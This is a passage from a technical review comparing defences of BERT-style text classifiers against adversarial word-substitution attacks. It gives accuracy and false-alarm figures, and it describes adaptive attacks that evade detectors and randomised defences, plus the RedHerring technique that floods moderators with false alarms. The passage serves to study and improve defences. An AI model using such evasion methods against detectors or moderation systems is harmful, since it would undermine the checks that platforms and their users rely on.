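Tuck and Verma claim an accuracy of over 85% across the 18 configurations. The average is 88.5%, but five configurations, all with BERT-Attack, fell short of 85%. The lowest was 75.5%, for DeBERTa on IMDb. Tuck and Verma had to write their own version of TextShield because the original code was unavailable, so its figures may understate its performance.

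Masking a word moved the embedding about twice as far in attacked texts as in ordinary ones, with an average sensitivity of 0.028 compared with 0.014. Tuck and Verma attribute this to the altered words, but the attacked text as a whole seems to be unstable. The ratio was almost the same when they masked random words (1.88) as when they masked the most important words (1.93), even though few of 20 random words in a long review would have been altered.

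Choosing words by importance still raised accuracy by 11 points on average. But the random version also gave every masked word the same importance score, so the LSTM lost the gradient information as well as the importance-based choice of words. Either loss could explain the difference.

GPS needs to mask only a few words. In tests with BERT-Attack on RoBERTa, masking five words gave more than 98% of the performance of masking 50. GPS therefore takes much less computation than WDR on long texts, but it requires the classifier's gradients and internal features, as well as labelled attacks.

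A detector's performance can depend heavily on which attacks it was trained on. A detector trained on TextFooler had an F1 score of 83.9% against BERT-Attack, while one trained on DeepWordBug scored 64.9%. Tuck and Verma did not test GPS on far-boundary attacks. The sensitivity that GPS measures may persist in such attacks, since ADDMU's masking test still worked on them, but GPS's LSTM has learned only from attacks that stopped when the label changed.

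## How the defences compare: accuracy, false alarms and cost

The only direct comparison of DISP, FGWS and RS&V comes from Wang and colleagues, who introduced RS&V. Each figure in the table is an average over five static attacks: the genetic attack, PWWS, the particle swarm attack, TextFooler and HLA.

| Dataset | Classifier | Accuracy, no defence (%) | DISP (%) | FGWS (%) | RS&V (%) | F1, DISP (%) | F1, FGWS (%) | F1, RS&V (%) |
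|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | CNN | 5.7 | 49.3 | 68.9 | 80.3 | 69.2 | 86.3 | 94.5 |
| IMDb | BERT | 14.6 | 66.6 | 82.0 | 88.7 | 79.6 | 91.8 | 96.5 |
| IMDb | RoBERTa | 22.3 | 68.6 | 83.7 | 90.3 | 77.7 | 91.6 | 96.3 |
| AG's News | CNN | 36.8 | 76.0 | 77.1 | 86.0 | 84.2 | 84.4 | 93.2 |
| AG's News | BERT | 65.2 | 84.6 | 88.4 | 91.7 | 78.9 | 87.1 | 92.1 |
| AG's News | RoBERTa | 72.2 | 85.0 | 87.4 | 90.8 | 75.7 | 83.1 | 91.6 |
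| Yahoo! Answers | CNN | 4.2 | 38.6 | 45.6 | 62.5 | 68.9 | 78.6 | 92.8 |
| Yahoo! Answers | BERT | 15.5 | 52.4 | 63.8 | 69.5 | 76.0 | 88.8 | 93.0 |
| Yahoo! Answers | RoBERTa | 26.0 | 51.7 | 64.7 | 67.7 | 68.3 | 87.7 | 89.8 |

(The paper prints an average of 92.8% for RS&V with BERT on AG's News, but the five results behind it average 91.7%.)

RS&V had the highest restored accuracy and F1 score in all 45 combinations of dataset, classifier and attack. With BERT on IMDb, it recovered 96% of the lost accuracy, compared with 87% for FGWS and 67% for DISP. Its lead over FGWS was 9 to 17 points for the CNNs but only 3 to 7 for BERT and RoBERTa.

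Shared synonym sources probably explain little of RS&V's lead. RS&V takes synonyms from WordNet and counter-fitted vectors, which PWWS and TextFooler also use, and this may have given it an advantage. But the particle swarm attack takes its substitutes from HowNet, and RS&V did about as well against it (88.5% for BERT on IMDb) as against PWWS (88.2%) and TextFooler (89.1%).

### When few texts are attacked

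Mozes and colleagues tested FGWS on equal numbers of attacked and ordinary texts. A deployed classifier will usually receive far more ordinary texts. If t is the true positive rate, f the false positive rate and π the share of incoming texts that are attacks, the share of flags that are right is

precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

On IMDb reviews, FGWS detected 76.4% of the texts altered by PWWS and wrongly flagged 9.3% of the unaltered ones. The table applies these rates to 10,000 incoming texts.

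| Attacked texts | Attacked texts flagged | Ordinary texts flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3,820 | 465 | 89% |
| 1,000 | 764 | 837 | 48% |
| 100 | 76 | 921 | 8% |
| 10 | 8 | 929 | 0.8% |

If one text in 100 is an attack, more than nine in ten flags are false alarms. FGWS would need a false positive rate below 0.8%, while still catching 76.4% of attacks, for half its flags to be correct. The simpler FGWS rule flags a text only if rewriting changes its label. It caught 63.8% of PWWS attacks on BERT with a false positive rate of 1.3%, so about a third of its flags would be correct.

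Yoo et al. and *RTD-Guard* both compare detectors at a false positive rate of 10%. If one text in 100 were an attack, only about 9% of the texts flagged at that rate would be attacks, even if the detector caught every attack. The detectors may do better at stricter settings, but their scores at 10% are a poor guide to how many attacks they would still catch.

An F1 score alone is even less informative. RS&V scored 96.5% for BERT on IMDb. If half the test texts were attacked, it could have reached that score by catching 93% of the attacks with no false alarms, in which case every flag would be right. It could also have done so by catching every attack and wrongly flagging 7% of ordinary texts. Only 12% of its flags would then be right at one attack per 100 texts. Wang and colleagues don't report the true and false positive rates needed to tell which happened.

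### What to do with a flagged text

The harm a false alarm does depends on how the system handles flagged texts. Yoo and colleagues argue for discarding them in some applications. A company that classifies reviews to find out what its customers think has no use for an attacker's review, even if it is labelled correctly. But at one attack per 100 texts, FGWS would also discard about 920 genuine reviews in every 10,000. FGWS tends to go wrong on rare words and names, so these reviews would not be a random sample.

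If staff reviewed the flagged texts, they would read about 13 for every attack they found, and they would never see 24 of the 100 attacks. The review could be worthwhile for a bank's fraud reports but probably not for film reviews.

Replacing the label automatically is cheaper and makes many false alarms harmless. In Wang and colleagues' tests, accuracy on ordinary texts changed by between −0.9 and +1.3 points with RS&V, −1.5 and +0.6 with FGWS, and −0.5 and +0.3 with DISP.

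Even a small loss of accuracy on ordinary texts matters when attacks are rare. For BERT on Yahoo! Answers, RS&V raised accuracy on attacked texts by 54 percentage points and lowered it on ordinary texts by 0.9. Taken at face value, these figures mean that RS&V would cause more errors than it corrected if attacks made up less than about 1.6% of the texts. A defender might accept that, since deliberate errors are often more harmful than accidental ones.

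In content moderation, the defender also knows which way an attack will push the label. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* that people have no reason to disguise a post that the classifier already accepts. A platform therefore needs to check only posts that the classifier labels harmless. With two categories, however, correcting the label of a flagged post means labelling it harmful, so human review is safer because every false alarm could remove an innocent post.

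### Why scores from different papers cannot be ranked

Experiments with the same defences, dataset, attacks and type of classifier can give quite different results, as they did when Mozes and colleagues and Wang and colleagues each tested DISP and FGWS with RoBERTa on IMDb.

| Attack | Experiment | After-attack accuracy (%) | F1, DISP (%) | F1, FGWS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | Mozes and colleagues | 47.7 | 78.3 | 85.4 |
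| Genetic | Wang and colleagues | 18.3 | 77.4 | 90.1 |
| PWWS | Mozes and colleagues | 41.0 | 75.4 | 82.3 |
| PWWS | Wang and colleagues | 29.9 | 70.0 | 89.1 |

FGWS leads DISP by 7 points under PWWS in one experiment and by 19 in the other. The attacks in the later experiment were much more damaging, most likely because the settings differed.

The composition of the test set also matters. Yoo and colleagues tested two ways to build one. Researchers can take the attacked and ordinary texts from separate samples and choose their proportions. They can also attack one sample and use its original texts as the ordinary ones, so that the proportions depend on how often the attack succeeds. Yoo and colleagues published their attacked texts because generating new ones is slow. The strict TextFooler variant, TF-adj, took up to 44 hours to produce 5,000 examples from IMDb.

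Limits on the attacker can change the results even more. On SST-2, TF-adj produced only about 80 successful attacks from 1,700 sentences, too few for Yoo and colleagues to use. Looser limits let more attacks succeed, but some of the altered texts no longer keep their original meaning. If an attack turns praise into criticism, a defence that restores the original label is counted as correct even though that label no longer fits the text.

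Li and colleagues' 2021 benchmark gave every attacker the same limits. They capped the synonyms at 50 per word because allowing more hardly lowered BERT's accuracy. Attackers could change up to 30% of the words in an AG's News article and 10% in an IMDb review. The cosine similarity between the sentence vectors of the original and altered texts had to be at least 0.84. The total number of queries to the classifier could not exceed 50 times the number of words in the text.

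The table gives BERT's accuracy for some of the methods the researchers tested. FreeLB++, their own variant of an earlier method, shifts word vectors in the most damaging direction, without the usual limit on the size of the shift, and trains the classifier on the results.

| Defence | AG's News, no attack (%) | AG's News, TextFooler (%) | IMDb, no attack (%) | IMDb, TextFooler (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
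| None | 94.5 | 19.1 | 92.1 | 10.3 |
| Training on attacked texts | 94.4 | 38.6 | 91.9 | 19.0 |
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 91.5 | 39.5 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 92.3 | 22.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 93.2 | 45.3 |

FreeLB++ did best under TextFooler on both datasets and also improved accuracy on ordinary texts. RanMASK did better on AG's News under BERT-Attack, with 49.5% against 41.8%.

The benchmark did not include DISP, FGWS, RS&V or SEM. RS&V's 89.1% under TextFooler on IMDb can't be compared directly with FreeLB++'s 45.3%, because RS&V was tested on texts that TextFooler had altered to fool an undefended classifier, whereas in the benchmark TextFooler searched for words that would fool the defended one.

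SAFER's results depend heavily on the choice of synonyms. Its certified accuracy for BERT on IMDb was 87.4%, but its accuracy in the benchmark was 39.5%. The certificate did not apply there because Li and colleagues gave the attacker a different synonym list and summed the logits instead of taking a vote.

They also measured the effect of the synonym list separately, using TextFooler on AG's News. SAFER's accuracy was 46.6% with the attacker's list and 31.8% with its own. The same change lowered accuracy by 16 points for DNE and 11 points for ASCC, two methods that train a classifier on blends of a word's vector with those of its synonyms. The two lists overlapped considerably. About 70% of the words in the defender's list also appeared in the attacker's, and for those words, the attacker's list contained 73% of the defender's synonyms.

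The defender's list was probably worse than the attacker's as well as different, which may explain part of the drop. The defender's list came from ordinary GloVe vectors, which often place antonyms close together, while the attacker's came from counter-fitted vectors. A test with two different lists of similar quality would show how much of the drop came from the mismatch alone.

A defender can't choose the attacker's thesaurus, so Li and colleagues recommend that researchers assume the defender has no access to it. SEM's published tests don't meet this standard, because the attackers used the same counter-fitted vectors as the defence.

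### Running cost

The table compares the work each defence does for one incoming text, including the original classification where the method needs it.

| Defence | Classifier passes | Other work per text | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEM | 1 | Table lookup for each word | Build the codebook and retrain the classifier |
| FGWS | 2 | Word counts and synonym lookup | Tune two thresholds |
| DISP | 1 | Two BERT models and a vector search | Train both models |
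| RS&V | 26 | Random synonym replacement | Build synonym sets and choose three settings |
| WDR | 1 plus 1 per word | Small decision-tree model | Train on attacked texts |
| RTD-Guard | 2 | ELECTRA discriminator | None beyond the public model |

SEM adds almost no computation at run time. FGWS roughly doubles it, though it can skip the second pass if it replaces no words.

Whether DISP or RS&V needs more computation depends on the classifier. DISP's two extra models should need far less than RS&V's 25 extra passes if the classifier is a BERT model, but if it is a small CNN, the 25 passes could need less than running BERT once. DISP's models also take up memory.

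RS&V can process its copies in parallel, which shortens the wait but does not reduce the computation. If one text in 100 is an attack, RS&V makes 2,500 extra passes per attacked text, and FGWS makes 100. Fewer copies may be enough. In Wang and colleagues' test with a CNN on AG's News, accuracy was high and stable from about 10 copies, which would mean 11 passes per text instead of 26.

A defender could also run FGWS first and use RS&V only on the texts it flags. With the rates above, FGWS would flag about a tenth of all texts, so RS&V would add an average of 2.5 passes per text. The combined system would still miss the 23.6% of attacks that FGWS does not flag.

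WDR needs more than 200 passes for an average IMDb review. RTD-Guard was the fastest detector in the *RTD-Guard* paper's timing test, which used AG's News texts altered by TextFooler.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons mostly cover detectors. *RedHerring Attack* independently tests FGWS on 1,000 attacked and 1,000 original texts from each of three datasets, and 436 of each from SST-2. FGWS classified 80% to 90% of the texts correctly, similar to or better than earlier results. WDR did well on AG's News but less consistently elsewhere, even though the researchers had trained a separate detector for each dataset.

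FGWS looks weaker in *RTD-Guard*, where its AUC fell to about 71% against BAE. That comparison is not fully independent of the one by Yoo and colleagues, since FGWS has identical detection rates on IMDb in both. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* notes that WDR and GradMask, unlike FGWS, can also detect altered characters. This matters on social media, where people often disguise words by misspelling them.

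Chai and colleagues tested defences on hate speech, rumours and extremist posts, assuming that the attacker knows how the detector works. Their rumour dataset consists of tweets averaging 21 words. The TF-adj attack succeeded on 58.3% of attempts against an undefended BERT and on 47.2% against SAFER. Having BERT fill random gaps in the text, as in the method of Li, Song and Qiu, was slightly worse than no defence, with the attack succeeding on 63.5% of attempts.

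Large language models did better. When a model rewrote each tweet to remove the attack, the attack success rate fell to 21.0%. Chai and colleagues' own method asks a LLaMA model for several paraphrases and averages the classifier's probabilities over these and the original. This lowered the rate to 16.4%, but generating the paraphrases takes much more computation than a classifier pass.

None of these studies compares DISP, RS&V or SEM with the newer methods. Even Chai and colleagues used BERT and four related models from 2019 as classifiers, so it is still unknown how the older defences compare on current models.

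## What happens when the attacker knows the defence

The comparison in which RS&V performed best used only static attacks. Wang and colleagues also ran the same five attacks against the classifier and its detector together, but only for a CNN on AG's News. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Attack | No defence | FGWS, static | FGWS, adaptive | RS&V, static | RS&V, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
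| Genetic | 43.6 | 76.2 | 48.3 | 84.1 | 83.3 |
| PWWS | 37.1 | 75.8 | 45.4 | 85.1 | 81.4 |
| Particle swarm | 36.4 | 76.2 | 42.7 | 86.8 | 84.8 |
| TextFooler | 34.8 | 77.5 | 50.7 | 86.0 | 85.0 |
| HLA | 41.9 | 80.0 | 50.9 | 88.1 | 89.4 |
| Mean | 38.8 | 77.1 | 47.6 | 86.0 | 84.8 |

FGWS lost about three quarters of its benefit. It raised mean accuracy by 38 points under static attacks and by only 9 under adaptive ones. RS&V lost 1.2 points on average. (The undefended figure for TextFooler is doubtful, because the paper gives 34.8% here and 24.8% in the static test. With 24.8%, the undefended mean is 36.8%.)

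The adaptive test measured accuracy but not F1. RS&V's final label is always the voted one, so an attacker who wants a wrong label has to change the vote. To also escape detection, the attacker must make the classifier's direct prediction the same wrong label. An attack that changed only the vote would produce a wrong label but also raise an alarm, so a human reviewer could still catch the error.

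Wang and colleagues left DISP out because running its extra models at every step of an attack takes too much computation. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022) did test it in *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models*, assuming that attackers can query the defended model repeatedly. Under TextFooler, DISP raised BERT's accuracy from 12.4% to 82.0% on IMDb and from 36.2% to 69.9% on SST-2. However, this test may overstate how well every defence in it works. SAFER reached 88.1% on IMDb in the same test, but only 39.5% when Li and colleagues ran TextFooler against it with BERT on the same dataset.

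### Why FGWS fails

Wang and colleagues suggest that the adaptive attacks got past FGWS by keeping to words common enough to pass its frequency threshold δ.

Mozes and colleagues had tested a similar possibility, with more hopeful results. In preliminary experiments, they limited attacks to substitutes as frequent as the words they replaced. The attacks became substantially weaker because fewer candidates were available. Mozes and colleagues gave no figures and left the question to future work.

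The two findings can both be true, because requiring equal frequency is much stricter than requiring a word to pass a threshold. "Ancient" is far rarer than "old", so the equal-frequency rule would forbid the swap, yet FGWS let it through. Suppose δ corresponds to 50 occurrences in the training data. An attacker replacing a word that occurs 3,000 times could use any synonym that occurs at least 50 times, but under the equal-frequency rule could use only those that occur about 3,000 times.

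An attack can remain dangerous even when a defence weakens it. Under adaptive attacks, FGWS kept accuracy about 9 points above the undefended level, but accuracy still fell below 50% on average.

The fall may have another explanation. FGWS sometimes replaces a harmless rare word with a misleading common one, and an attacker who searches against the defended system will keep any change that triggers such a mistake. Such an attack wouldn't need harmful common words.

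Researchers could separate these explanations by running the same attack on the same classifier under three rules: any synonym, only synonyms above δ, and only synonyms of equal frequency. If the attack stayed strong under the threshold rule but became much weaker under the equal-frequency rule, the two findings would be consistent and the threshold would be the weakness. If it became much weaker under both, FGWS's rewriting would be the more likely cause.

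### Evading a trained detector

Wang, Bao and colleagues tested a different kind of detector, a BERT model trained on ordinary texts and texts altered by four attacks. On static TextFooler attacks, it caught 89.6% of the altered texts on SST-2 and 83.2% on IMDb. They then changed the attacks so that an altered text counted as a success only if the classifier mislabelled it and the detector did not flag it.

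| Dataset | Attack | Success rate, no detector (%) | Success rate, detector must pass the text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | TextFooler | 60.9 | 35.9 |
| SST-2 | BERT-Attack | 87.3 | 11.7 |
| IMDb | TextFooler | 86.6 | 41.9 |
| IMDb | BERT-Attack | 87.4 | 18.2 |

Wang, Bao and colleagues read the drop as a sign that classifiers are more robust than published attacks suggest, because most successful attacks use unnatural text. However, the share of attempts that both fooled the classifier and went undetected was higher when the attack took the detector into account. On SST-2, static TextFooler succeeded in 60.9% of attempts and the detector missed 10.4% of those successes, so about 6% of all attempts succeeded undetected. With the attack that took the detector into account, the share was 36%. On IMDb, it rose from about 15% to 42%.

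By the same arithmetic, about 14% of static BERT-Attack attempts on SST-2 should have succeeded unnoticed, but only 11.7% of adaptive attempts did. Knowing about the detector can't make an attacker worse off, since the attacker could still submit the static texts. The adaptive search must have missed texts that the static one found, unless the gap is sampling error.

### When randomness misleads the search

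RS&V was also more accurate under the adaptive HLA attack (89.4%) than under the static one (88.1%), although an adaptive attacker could have reused the static texts. Chance can explain this difference of 1.3 points, which has a margin of error of about 2.8 points if each test used 1,000 separately drawn texts. By the same calculation, only the fall under PWWS, from 85.1% to 81.4%, is clearly larger than chance would explain.

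Reusing static texts would hardly change RS&V's mean, but an attacker could also run all five adaptive attacks on each text and submit whichever result works. Accuracy would then be at most 81.4%, the figure for PWWS alone. RS&V labelled 91.3% of unattacked texts correctly, so accuracy could be as low as 59% if the five attacks succeeded on entirely different texts. The published figures don't show where in that range accuracy would fall.

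It is unclear whether RS&V removes the classifier's weakness or only hides it from the attacker's search. Wang and colleagues attribute RS&V's strength to its uncertainty, which makes it harder for an attack to find good substitutions. That explanation is worrying because an attacker can adapt the search. For this reason, the standard for adaptive testing requires a defence to do more than disrupt existing attacks. That standard comes from research on images, notably *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* by Tramèr and colleagues (2020).

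Randomness makes the more harmful substitutions harder to recognise but doesn't remove them, so an attacker can still find them by trying each one repeatedly and averaging the answers. Suppose one substitution lowers the system's confidence in the right label by 5 points and another by 2, and randomness adds an error with a standard deviation of 10 points to every answer. An attack that tries each substitution once will rank them correctly only 58% of the time. Averaging over 5 tries of each raises this to 68%, 25 tries to 86%, and 100 tries to 98%.

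Experiments on SST-2 by Wang, Bao and colleagues show how large this effect can be. They altered each text before BERT classified it, using one of four methods: replacing a quarter of the words with random synonyms, inserting random neutral adverbs, refilling part of the sentence with a masked language model, or translating the text into another language and back. They first applied each method to the texts produced by finished static attacks, then ran the attacks against BERT with the method in place. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

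| Alteration | TextFooler, static | TextFooler, adaptive | BERT-Attack, static | BERT-Attack, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 36.2 | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| Random synonyms | 59.6 | 74.5 | 35.2 | 68.5 |
| Random adverbs | 54.9 | 71.0 | 43.7 | 61.0 |
| Refilled words | 57.2 | 67.6 | 43.1 | 59.5 |
| Back-translation | 76.6 | 36.0 | 54.1 | 8.5 |

With random synonyms as the defence, accuracy under BERT-Attack was 68.5% when the attack searched against the defended system and 35.2% when it reused texts made for the bare classifier. An attacker who knows the defence can still reuse those texts, so accuracy against such an attacker is at most 35.2%. Testing only the attack that searched against the defended system would have overestimated the protection by more than 33 points.

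Back-translation did best against static attacks but gave no protection against adaptive ones. Wang, Bao and colleagues' explanation is that the translation model is itself a neural network, so an attack can exploit it. Another likely reason is that a translation system usually gives the same output for the same input, so an attacker searching for substitutions gets consistent results.

### Averaging over the randomness

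In image research, attackers usually get around a randomised defence with Expectation over Transformation. If the defence applies a random change t to an input x before classifier f processes it, the attacker works with the average output over many random changes, E[f(t(x))], instead of any single output f(t(x)). For images, the attacker can follow the gradient of this average, because it equals the average of the gradients.

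Text attacks don't usually use gradients, but they can average a classifier's scores over several randomised versions of a text. Wang, Bao and colleagues modified TextFooler and BERT-Attack to do this, using the mean score from five versions of each trial text. They appear to have tested their full system, in which a trained detector flags a text and random synonyms then replace a quarter of its words. Accuracy fell in all eight tests, by 1.9 to 7.4 points. Under TextFooler, it fell from 72.3% to 65.8% on SST-2 and from 89.2% to 87.3% on IMDb.

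They regard this as a limited effect because a text has a finite number of possible substitutions, the search doesn't use gradients, and few harmful combinations may survive randomisation. They conclude that averaging mostly helps an attack discard unstable texts.

Their argument is only partly convincing. They say that randomisation works partly by corrupting the scores that attacks use to rank words, and averaging reduces that corruption. Five versions are also very few. In the example above, five tries per substitution improved the ranking only from 58% to 68%. A test with 50 or 100 versions would show whether accuracy levels off or keeps falling.

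Wang, Bao and colleagues did not run this attack on RS&V, and their result doesn't apply directly to it. Their defence classifies one random version of a flagged text, while RS&V sums the logits of 25. Summing removes much of the noise in the attacker's feedback, which may be why RS&V's adaptive scores are close to its static ones. An adaptive attack with fairly clear feedback still failed on most texts, which counts in RS&V's favour.

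There are also reasons for doubt. At the 60% replacement rate, an attacker's word stays in about 40% of the copies. In the others, RS&V replaces it with a synonym of the attacker's word, not of the original. An attacker who chose the right substitutes could therefore influence many copies at once. AG's News is also an easy dataset to defend, so results on it don't show how well RS&V would work on film reviews.

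Wang and colleagues varied the number of copies only under static attacks. Repeating that experiment with adaptive attacks would help show whether RS&V's strength comes from noise or from the vote. If it comes from noise, accuracy would start to fall as more copies gave the attacker a steadier signal, whereas accuracy would hold if it comes from the vote.

### Substitutes outside SEM's clusters

SEM's encoding always gives the same result, so an attack on the defended classifier gets accurate feedback without having to average out any randomness. SEM's results are still open to doubt because Wang and colleagues took the attacker's vocabulary from the same counter-fitted vectors they used for SEM's clusters.

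How much other sources differ depends on the word. Chiang and Lee list 30 candidates from three sources for the word "on" in one sentence. Only three of the counter-fitted neighbours ("in", "to" and "for") are also among BERT's predictions when the word is masked. Seven are among its predictions when the word is left in place. "On" is an extreme case because it has few synonyms, but it shows that a language model's suggestions can have little overlap with a list of neighbouring vectors.

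An attacker needs few substitutes outside a word's cluster. If nine of a word's ten substitutes share its code, an attacker who tries them all will find that those nine have no effect and use the tenth. The classifier then receives a different code, and SEM doesn't train the classifier to resist that change.

Wang and colleagues' experiments with cluster size give some idea of the damage, because smaller clusters exclude more of the attacker's synonyms. With the distance limit at 0.1, BERT did slightly worse under the genetic and greedy attacks than without SEM. With five neighbours per word instead of ten, BERT's results hardly changed, and the CNN and the recurrent networks still did better than with adversarial training.

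These results suggest that a modest number of words from outside SEM's list would weaken it without destroying it, at least for BERT. They don't test this directly, because even the smallest clusters came from the same vectors as the attacker's synonyms. The closest evidence from an attack with a separate synonym source is for SAFER, which lost 15 points on AG's News when its list no longer matched the attacker's. SEM relies more on its list than SAFER does, so a direct test with substitutes from WordNet, HowNet or a language model might well show a larger loss.

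### Making the detector cry wolf

Someone who knows about a detector can also try to get it switched off. *RedHerring Attack*, published in September 2025, describes a website where a detector checks the texts that the classifier lets through, and moderators review whatever the detector flags. The attacker submits texts that the classifier labels correctly but the detector flags. After enough wasted reviews, the moderators may stop trusting the detector, or the company may drop it.

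The attack requires access to the confidence scores of both the classifier and the detector. It adds words that are meant to leave the text's meaning unchanged. In one film review, changing "feel fresh" to "feel more fresh" made WDR report an attack with 80% confidence, while the classifier still gave the right label with 93% confidence.

The tests covered WDR, FGWS and UAPAD, a detector that adds a precomputed disturbance to each input and flags the text if the label changes. The table gives the share of texts that each detector flagged before and after the attack, averaged over three classifiers.

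| Dataset | WDR, before (%) | WDR, after (%) | FGWS, before (%) | FGWS, after (%) | UAPAD, before (%) | UAPAD, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 13.0 | 39.5 | 16.7 | 65.1 | 12.7 | 58.0 |
| IMDb | 13.8 | 34.2 | 10.8 | 82.0 | 23.2 | 43.7 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 34.0 | 87.5 | 16.1 | 86.2 | 24.9 | 73.9 |
| SST-2 | 37.1 | 91.6 | 25.5 | 85.2 | 32.8 | 74.1 |

On average, detection accuracy fell by 62 points for FGWS and by 39 for each of the other two detectors. The paper's table of false positive rates mostly repeats these falls, so it understates how many texts the detectors flagged. The classifiers' accuracy rose by 3 to 8 points because the attack rejects any added word that would produce a wrong label. The SST-2 averages include a DistilBERT model that labelled only 55.7% of ordinary texts correctly, barely better than guessing.

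FGWS's threshold probably explains much of its poor result. These tests used γ = 0.05, so any drop in confidence of more than 5 percentage points triggered an alarm. The paper instead notes that FGWS does not replace frequent words, but that would explain missed attacks better than false alarms.

Whether these alarms count as false depends partly on the definition, since someone did tamper with the texts, but they still waste moderators' time. In a small study, the majority judgement of three annotators agreed with the detector on 41% of these texts, compared with 67% of texts altered by PWWS and 87% of unaltered texts.

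The proposed remedy is to ignore an alarm when the classifier is very confident in its label. On AG's News, setting the limit at about 90% confidence raised FGWS's accuracy on the manipulated texts from 34.9% to 82.6%, but lowered the share of PWWS attacks it caught from 96.8% to 88.9%. Retraining WDR on manipulated texts helped much less, adding 5 to 9 points on Rotten Tomatoes.

This remedy relies on real attacks leaving the classifier unsure. It would therefore suppress the alarm for nearly all of Yin and colleagues' far-boundary attacks, which continue until the classifier is at least 90% confident in the wrong label. *RedHerring Attack* tests the remedy only against ordinary PWWS attacks.

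The paper leaves detectors that use randomness, including RS&V, to future work. To make RS&V raise a false alarm, an attacker would need a text that the classifier labels correctly but whose random variants mostly get another label. If the system automatically adopted the majority label from the variants, it would also misclassify the text.

### What a sound adaptive test requires

The attack has to run against the whole deployed system, including its flagging of suspicious texts. Researchers should count the texts that get a wrong label and, separately, those that also avoid being flagged. They should also run the static attack's texts through the defended system and, for each original text, keep the most damaging result from any attack. Accuracy under the adaptive test then can't exceed accuracy under the static one.

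For a randomised defence, the attack should average over an increasing number of random versions until the classifier's accuracy stops falling. The final score should come from new random draws. Otherwise an attack can appear to succeed because of one unlucky vote, or appear to fail because the researchers tested its text only once.

The attacker's substitutes should come from several sources, including at least one the defender did not use. Every attacker should work under the same limits, as in Li and colleagues' benchmark. Human readers should also check whether a sample of the texts that fooled the classifier kept their meaning. Where a certificate exists, it gives a lower limit on accuracy that holds however well the attacker searches, provided the attacker makes only changes the certificate covers.

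Such tests take a lot of computation. RS&V needs 26 classifications for each query. If an attack makes 300 queries per text, averaging over 25 repeats brings the total to 195,000 classifications per text, or 195 million for a sample of 1,000 texts. That is feasible with a small CNN, but with BERT researchers would probably have to test fewer texts and accept a wider margin of error.
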